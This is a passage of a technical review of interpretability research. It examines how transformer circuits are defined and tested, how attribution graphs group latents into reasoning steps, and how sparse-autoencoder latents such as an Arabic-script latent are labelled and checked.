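| 10.1 | 0.474 | Backup name mover |
| 9.9 | 0.458 | Name mover |
| 9.6 | 0.437 | Name mover |
| 5.0 | 0.425 | None |
| 10.7 | 0.367 | Negative name mover |

The circuit's other two induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, are not in the top ten. This is consistent with an appendix in which Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" induction heads. In the indirect-object task, 5.8 gave less than 10% of its attention to the token after the first "John". But others tend to call them induction heads without this caveat. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the language model GPT-5 lists 5.8 as a canonical induction head.

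Among the duplicate-token heads, head 0.5 replaced head 0.10. Head 0.5 had the highest score for attending to earlier copies of a token, and head 3.0, which Balogh had rejected as a Bloom filter head, had the second highest. Wang and colleagues had also called head 0.10 fuzzy. All the previous-token heads kept their label.

The evidence that heads 5.8 and 5.9 help with indirect objects came from patching them on the task's own sentences, so their low induction scores don't refute it. The scores do show that the label is a poor guide to what the two heads do elsewhere. Nor does a high induction score reliably indicate a role in this task, since 5.1 has the highest score and isn't in the circuit. Even 5.5 and 6.9, which pass both tests, have an unusual role in the circuit. An induction head normally raises the logit of the token it attends to, which would be "went" here, but the circuit uses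 its output to locate the first "John".

Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head only one label. They classed the unlabelled head 5.0, which scored 0.425, as an induction head, but kept 9.9 as a name mover even though it scored higher, at 0.458. They acknowledged the problem for 10.7, which remains a negative name mover despite its high induction score. A threshold in the wide gap between 0.849 and 0.474 would have selected five induction heads, only two of which belong to the circuit.

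### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests to check that they had included the right heads. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in $C$ work normally. The researchers replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name should come next but removes information about which name. They left the MLPs running, so the circuit describes only the attention heads. The model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

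The first test, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, and Wang and colleagues therefore say that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness can miss redundant parts. Suppose a model has two separate branches, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for a logit difference of 4. $C_1$ alone is then perfectly faithful, even though the model also uses $C_2$. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same components. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

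$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is the whole of $C_1$, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still scores 4 thanks to $C_2$. The gap of 4 reveals that $C_1$ is incomplete.

The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, so the third test, minimality, excludes unnecessary parts. For every component $v$ in the circuit there must be some set $K$ of other components for which

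$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the example, removing a part of $C_1$ from the combined circuit changes nothing while $C_2$ still works. But if $K$ is $C_2$, removing that part lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so the part belongs.

The indirect-object circuit did less well on completeness than on faithfulness. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Removing random subsets or whole classes produced small gaps. But when they built subsets head by head to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Every component passed the minimality test in that it had an effect of at least 1% of the original difference for some choice of $K$.

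These tests don't identify a unique circuit. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with a simpler one, about half the size, that leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the fuzzy heads. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, but the search for the worst subset found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The researchers also say that which backup heads are included makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour, so other selections would have scored about as well.

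Applying the formulas requires deciding what counts as "small" and "large". If an effect of 1% is enough for membership, the circuit has 26 heads. A stricter threshold would exclude some of the backup name movers, which had the smallest effects.

### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% also depends on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with different choices. They reported the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers,

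$$100 \times \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}.$$

The same circuit's scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the method. A score below 0% means the circuit favours the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does.

Ablating the connections between components (edges) gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole components (nodes). Replacing activations with those from another sentence (resample ablation) tended to give lower scores than replacing them with an average. Scores also fell when the researchers ablated heads at every token position, instead of sparing each head at the positions where the circuit uses it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the closest test of their claim is to ablate all the other connections, which gave a median score well over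 100%.

The circuit's score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives $2/2.5$, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores from the other order. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name.

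Some of these disagreements come from asking different questions. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero (zero ablation) destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit. But resampling the connection's value from another input leaves the information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary. Three automatic search methods appeared to make mistakes when the researchers graded them against the circuit defined by zero ablation, but all three were perfectly accurate against the circuit defined by resampling.

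The same choice arises with indirect objects. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, whereas mean ablation tests only for the part that chooses between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. But this explains only some of the variation, because the question "How does the model choose the name?" doesn't determine whether to average before or after dividing.

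### Counting the circuits that fit

Even when the test is fixed, many circuits can pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

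They then tried to explain each circuit as a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR. An explanation had to consistently match every neuron's high and low activations to a gate's 1s and 0s. On average, each circuit had 535.8 such explanations.

The count of 85 somewhat overstates the problem because this test corresponds only to faithfulness. Adding an unnecessary neuron to a perfect circuit may leave it perfect, but a minimality test would exclude the larger version. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations still left more than one candidate.

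They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as

$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \quad\text{or as}\quad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". To test whether a group of neurons stores $a \land b$, as the first algorithm requires, a researcher can run the network on the inputs 1 and 1 but give those neurons the activations they had on 1 and 0. In the algorithm, this changes $a \land b$ from 1 to 0 and the answer from 0 to 1. If the network's answer changes in the same way, the match passes. The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

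Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test could not show which one the network used. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms.

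XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some noise that the researchers added), so there are few cases in which rival explanations could make different predictions. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not enumerate circuits in the rest of the network, and these results do not establish how many circuits would fit a behaviour of GPT-2.

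Their proposed remedy draws on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one at a high level. The swapping test comes from this theory but checks only the neurons that the researcher has matched to a variable. The full theory would also require the researcher to account for all the other neurons or give a causal reason for leaving them out. Completeness is a similar requirement, and the indirect-object circuit did worst on that test.

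### A broad definition and a sparser network

Barez and colleagues define a circuit more broadly, as parts that "jointly contribute to a particular computation or model behaviour". They don't require it to be complete, minimal or unique, so both versions of the indirect-object circuit count, as do all 85 circuits in the XOR network. For circuits meant to explain a capability, the survey describes success as recovering the model's performance on a set of prompts, which is again faithfulness. A score like this measures how good a circuit is, not whether something counts as one.

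A different approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and a circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between its nodes.

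The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the prediction error below a target, with every other node fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary, dense models with similar overall performance.

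The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output as its value, to copy the mark's type to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine in the circuit, so a researcher can see what the circuit leaves out. Across the tasks, the circuits preserved performance when researchers ablated everything else, and removing the circuits severely harmed performance.

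Other circuits were harder to isolate. The main components of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some nodes in the more complex circuits still had several functions. The pruning algorithm also left in unnecessary nodes, which the researchers removed by hand. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness, so the objections of Miller and colleagues still apply. Small circuits also aren't necessarily unique, and Gao and colleagues did not count how many others would have passed the test.

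Sparsity may also make individual connections easier to understand. In dense models, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. This suggests that the two models represent the mark in related ways, but it doesn't show that the dense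 model has the same 12-node circuit.

### Whether a circuit has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the system, and several explanations can do that. For instance, physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions.

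The circuits described here have supported some predictions. Because the indirect-object circuit relies on detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more errors if both names were repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

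The bracket-counting circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the full sparse model, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

How much uniqueness matters depends on what the circuit is used for. The simpler version of the indirect-object circuit also detects repeated names, so researchers could have used it to find the same confusing sentences. But someone trying to disable the behaviour might remove the three name movers and expect the model to fail. The backup heads would take over, and the logit difference would fall by only 5%.

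## Attribution graphs: latents grouped by hand into the steps of a circuit

The nodes of the indirect-object circuit are whole attention heads, and each head may do several unrelated jobs. Latents are usually more specific, but a circuit built from them can have hundreds of nodes even for a short prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how to draw such a circuit, called an attribution graph, for a single prompt. A researcher then sorts the latents into groups called supernodes and reads the steps of the model's reasoning from them.

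### A replacement model made of latents

The latents come from a transcoder. Whereas an SAE rewrites a layer's activations, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents can take the place of the MLP's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If $a^k$ lists the strengths of the latents at layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

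$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell} a^{k}.$$

Putting these predictions in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.

To study one prompt, they patch the replacement until it reproduces the original's output exactly. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and copy the original's attention patterns instead of recomputing them. With these and the rescaling steps frozen, each latent's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

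$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the direct connections between them. If a "Texas" latent receives 3 from a "Dallas" latent, 1 from a "state" latent and 1 from an error node, then "Dallas" supplies 60% of its input.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix $A$, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

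$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

A path of two edges with shares of 0.6 and 0.5 contributes 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine out of ten nodes. One prompt's graph had 27 nodes at a threshold of 70%, 55 at 80% and 236 at 95%. The researchers call their choice of threshold arbitrary.

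### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer.

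The researchers labelled latents by looking at texts that activate them, then grouped latents with related meanings and similar roles in the graph. Some groups, such as "Dallas", "capital" and "Texas", represent something the prompt mentions or implies. Others, such as "say a capital" and "say Austin", contain latents that push the model towards a particular next word or kind of word. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, but also uses a shortcut that doesn't go through "Texas".

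In this account, each step is a group of latents, because single latents are often too specific to correspond to a step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, so "say 'during'" could only name a group of latents.

Their grounds for grouping vary. Latents may fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output or have similar edges, and the researchers choose among these "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". Two of their other prompts show how this works:

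- The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. All that matters for an acronym is that it starts with D, and all three promote the same later nodes, so they form one group.
- For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one group contains latents for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities. It also contains polysemantic latents, including one that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

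The second group would not meet almost any rule about what its members respond to. The researchers generally prefer that latents in a group promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction, but they don't strictly require it. A latent qualifies if it resembles the others in some respect that matters for the prompt, so the same latent could belong to different groups on different prompts.

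### Interventions on the groups

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the Dallas groups before testing them, so they could not regroup the latents to fit the results. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's completions were no longer capitals.

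A graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" has a "California" group in the corresponding place. Inhibiting the "Texas" latents in the original prompt and activating the "California" ones made the model answer "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

Some of these results are more informative than others. An edge is calculated from the connections between two latents, and the interventions hold attention fixed, so the direct effect of one group on the next will almost certainly match the graph. Effects further along could fail to appear, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The answer "Sacramento" is therefore much better evidence for an intermediate state than the drop in the "Texas" group's activity after inhibiting the "Dallas" group.

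The test is weaker evidence about which latents belong in the group. The researchers changed all the "Texas" latents at once, so a group that included a few latents with no effect, or left out a few that contributed, could also have passed. Group size also affects how strong an intervention has to be. In the acronym example, inhibiting "say \_A", which contains a single latent, had only a minor effect at the strength used for other groups, one of which had six latents, but a clear effect at five times that strength.

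### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they think their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the loss comes from the transcoder. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect on a graph with two scores. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. One example graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. When Claude refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled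 text were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

Because attribution graphs copy the model's attention patterns, they don't explain why the model attends to a particular token. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", an induction head raises the probability of "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "say Sally", but not why the model attended to "Sally", which is the central part of the mechanism. The graphs also omit inactive latents by default, even when the answer depends on another latent suppressing one of them.

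Turning the pruned graph into a diagram of groups loses further information. Ameisen and colleagues leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as latents for "this is a math problem". They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining groups explain, and leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible.

### Whether another grouping would tell another story

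The arrows in the diagram depend on who is in each group. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the weight of the arrow as

$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} x_t \sum_{s\in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} x_t},$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $x_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group.

Suppose a single latent, "say Austin", gets 40% of its input from a latent for the word "Texas", 30% from a latent for "Dallas" and 30% from a latent that fires on the names of Texan cities. The Texan cities latent could reasonably be grouped with either of the other two. If it is grouped with "Texas", 70% of the input comes through the state, and a reader of the diagram would think that the model mainly reasons in two steps. If it is grouped with "Dallas", every latent and edge stays the same, but 60% of the input comes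 through the shortcut, and a reader would think that the model mainly relies on a memorised association.

A researcher could even merge "Dallas" and "Texas" into a group called "places in Texas", which would remove the intermediate step from the graph. But replacing only the "Texas" latents was enough to change the answer to "Sacramento", and this is evidence for some intermediate representation of the state however the latents are grouped. An estimate of how much the model relies on that representation might still depend on the grouping.

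The number of steps also depends on the transcoder, which itself does some grouping. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but the ordinary transcoders had also shown "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, a single arrow from the city to the country misdescribes the model.

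### Automatic grouping

Annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours, and Ameisen and colleagues found that none of the clustering methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) later released *Circuit-Tracer*, a public library for making attribution graphs, with hand-annotated examples that others could use for comparison.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the latents. It describes each latent, proposes groups for the 50 most influential ones, assigns the rest, and then merges or drops groups that seem redundant. The researchers compared the results with 15 hand-annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using two tests. In one, a language model reads a description of a group and has to pick the group's member from ten latents. In the other,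 it has to pick, from ten texts, the five that activate a member of the group.

| Grouping | Latents grouped per graph | Groups per graph | Picking the latent | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 latents | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all latents | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

Both tests measure how coherent a group is, not whether the automatic groups contain the same latents as the human ones. The first test also favours the automatic method because it grades groups on the latents' descriptions, which that method uses to sort them. People may have grouped two latents because of their edges, which the automatic method ignores. On the second test, which uses actual texts, the automatic and human groups did about equally well.

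The researchers then ran 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The method produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the others it missed relevant latents, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and can presumably infer Texas from Dallas, so the prompt alone might bias it toward a "Texas" group. But setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it, so the groups do affect the output. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its groups were too coarse to show the known structure.

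Birardi and Paulo group latents by how they respond to a set of related prompts. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they compare their result for the Dallas prompt in a Gemma 2 model with a public human annotation:

| | Latents | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

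The automatic version explains more, as expected with more than twenty times as many latents. The scores depend on which latents a researcher keeps, so they are of little use for judging the grouping. Moving a latent from the "Dallas" group to the "Texas" group would leave both scores unchanged.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, replace judgements of meaning with a numerical measure of role. They work with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of latents. For each neuron, they calculate how much every token in the prompt contributes to its activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. Two neurons get a similarity score for their inputs, $u$, and another for their effects, $v$, which the researchers combine as

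$$\frac{2uv}{u+v},$$

after replacing negative values with zero. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" might have $u = 0.9$, but if they promote different answers and $v$ is only 0.1, the result is 0.18. An ordinary average would be 0.5. An algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, and the researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

Arora and colleagues wanted groups that are internally similar, not too unequal in size and free of neurons with opposite effects, but these aims conflict. With 64 groups, their preferred method had a silhouette score of 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where scores near 0 mean that groups overlap. Another version reached 0.27, but its groups were much less equal in size, and 5.2% of neuron pairs within them had entirely opposite effects, compared with 0.0% for the preferred method. With 16 groups, the preferred method scored only 0.07. At least by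 this measure, the neurons involved in naming capitals don't fall into well-separated clusters, so two careful researchers could easily draw different boundaries.

### Sorting latents by relevance

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), uses SAE latents as nodes and describes behaviour over a whole set of prompts instead of just one. The researchers compare pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with a metric $m$ for how strongly the model prefers the plural verb. They estimate the effect of giving a latent the activation it has on the other input as

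$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{other}} - a\big),$$

and keep the latents for which the average effect is large. If a latent for singular nouns has an activation of 2 on "teacher" and 0 on "teachers", and the slope is −0.5, the estimated effect is 1. As in attribution graphs, error terms are nodes too.

About 500 nodes explained most of Gemma 2 2B's performance on matching verbs to subjects, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 50,000 to explain half. Marks and colleagues also grouped latents by hand to explain how the model handles sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have". They found groups that detect whether a noun is plural, detect where the relative clause begins and ends, or promote the matching verb. To keep the work manageable, they annotated a smaller circuit of 223 nodes. Its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning that it recovers only about a fifth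 of the performance that the full model gains from information about the particular sentence.

A method called SHIFT does not require an account of the circuit's steps. A person looks at the latents that a classifier uses, marks those irrelevant to the task and ablates them. One test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. In the training descriptions, gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could succeed by relying on gender. SHIFT improved how well it generalised.

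SHIFT also depends on human judgement, but the person only decides whether each latent is relevant, and the classifier's accuracy on male nurses and female professors shows whether those decisions were good. There is no such external check on whether a latent for Texan cities belongs with "Dallas" or with "Texas". Some latents would still be hard to sort in SHIFT, because ablating one that fires mainly on descriptions of female nurses would remove information about both gender and profession.

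## Labels for latents: from Arabic script to brain science

Researchers have to work out what each latent responds to before they can group latents or mark them as irrelevant. They usually base labels such as "Texas" or "brain sciences" on the texts that activate the latent most strongly. Such a label defines the latent by typical examples, all of which are cases where the latent fired.

### Naming a latent from its strongest examples

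To label a latent by hand, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text, ranks passages by the latent's highest activation in each, reads the top twenty or so, and writes down what they have in common. Nobody can do this for millions of latents, so language models now write most labels.

The method was first used on neurons in 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 the texts that most strongly activated each neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked it for a short explanation. To test each explanation, they had a model use it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new text. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in their survey of such methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or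 more.

The examples that activate a latent most strongly may be unrepresentative, because most of its activations are weaker. Some recent studies therefore include weaker examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples texts from several levels of activation, then checks the label by having a language model predict the level for other texts. *ScopeSAE* (2026) still follows the older practice of basing both labels and scores on top examples alone.

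Weaker examples don't help if all the texts are of the same kind. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Judging by the sentences from one dataset that most strongly activated it, a neuron in BERT seemed to encode a single, simple concept, but the top sentences from another dataset suggested a different concept. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons, so it could also happen with latents.

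They gave two reasons for the illusion. The first is that sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common, even if the direction doesn't encode it. The second is that a typical dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. If a dataset of news reports contained no recipes, for example, nobody reading its top examples for a "court cases" neuron would discover that the neuron also fires on recipes.

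### The Arabic-script latent

A stronger test needs a way to recognise the concept that doesn't depend on the latent. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents whose concepts a computer program could recognise, and one of these was latent 3450 in their dictionary of 4,096, which seemed to respond to Arabic script. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in a few blocks of their own. This allowed the researchers to estimate a score for each token $s$:

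$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}.$$

The score is positive if the token is more common in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole. If a token makes up 2% of Arabic-script text but only 0.003% of all text, the ratio is about 667 and the score is its natural logarithm, 6.5. A full stop that makes up 3% of Arabic-script text and 4% of all text would score −0.3.

Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but these made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share, the latent's specificity, ranged from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Bricken and colleagues give more weight to strong activations because these have larger effects on the model's predictions.

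The latent was more specific than sensitive. In a random sample of texts, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent, 3134, fired in exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. Latent 3450 typically fires only on the second, while latent 3399 fires on the first.

This makes sense because the model's task is to predict the next token. After the first half of a character it has to predict the second half, and after "al-" it has to predict the beginning of a noun or adjective. If these situations require different predictions, separate latents for them can be useful, although all of them would look like "Arabic script" to someone reading their top examples.

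As a joint measure of specificity and sensitivity, Bricken and colleagues calculated the correlation between the latent's activation and the Arabic-script score over 40 million tokens, counting the score only as above or below zero. It was 0.74. If the latent were also simply on or off, the correlation for such a rare concept would be approximately

$$\sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}},$$

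so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. The latent's activations in fact vary in strength, which makes this only a rough guide.

Other evidence supports the label. When the researchers ablated the latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. A second transformer, trained from different random parameters, had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of latent 3450. The layer's neurons showed almost no sign of the concept. Only one had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only in a single example.

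Even a computable rule can define a concept incorrectly. Bricken and colleagues tested a DNA latent against a rule that looked for random strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The latent correctly detected DNA sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing letters, which the rule missed.

### Brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions

Bricken and colleagues said they picked these latents because they were easy to test. Most concepts have no equivalent of the Unicode block that identifies Arabic script. One of their examples is text about fantasy games, which is hard to recognise with a simple program.

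In Anthropic's updates from July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tried using a language model instead of a rule. They tested four latents that the company had highlighted earlier that year in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents were labeled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The researchers already knew that the concept was usually present when each latent fired. They now wanted to find out how often the latent fired when the concept was present.

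1. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance to each from 0 to 10, after writing out its reasoning.
2. The researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or 10. There were too few for the Golden Gate Bridge, so they continued with the other three concepts.
3. They ran Claude 3 Sonnet on each snippet within a longer passage of 2,048 tokens, and counted the concept as detected if the latent was active on any token in the snippet.

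Different versions of Claude mostly agreed on the ratings, and so did the researchers when they checked some by hand. Yet all three latents were inactive on most of the snippets. The brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10. The transit latent did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attractions latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

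The researchers then counted how many of these snippets activated each latent in the dictionary. The three named latents ranked roughly in the top 0.1% to 10%, but far from first. The latent that fired most often on brain science responded to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people, which aren't always about the brain. The researchers couldn't interpret the latent that fired most often on transit. For tourist attractions, a latent for their history fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, but not on all lower-rated snippets.

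Some of the gaps had the same explanation as in the Arabic case. For example, another latent fired very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences latent was inactive. Turner and his colleagues suggest that a family of latents may cover a topic together, each in slightly different situations. If so, the sensitivity of a single latent is a poor measure of how well the SAE captures the concept. But they could not find a set of interpretable latents that accounted for all the clear instances, and they say that in the worst case the SAE may be missing part of what the model has learned.

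They concluded that researchers should describe latents more carefully, since a latent may be "subtly related to a concept rather than fully representing that concept". The labelling method makes it easy to overstate the match. Writing a label to fit the passages where a latent fires strongly more or less ensures high specificity on similar passages, but those passages don't show how often the concept occurs without the latent firing.

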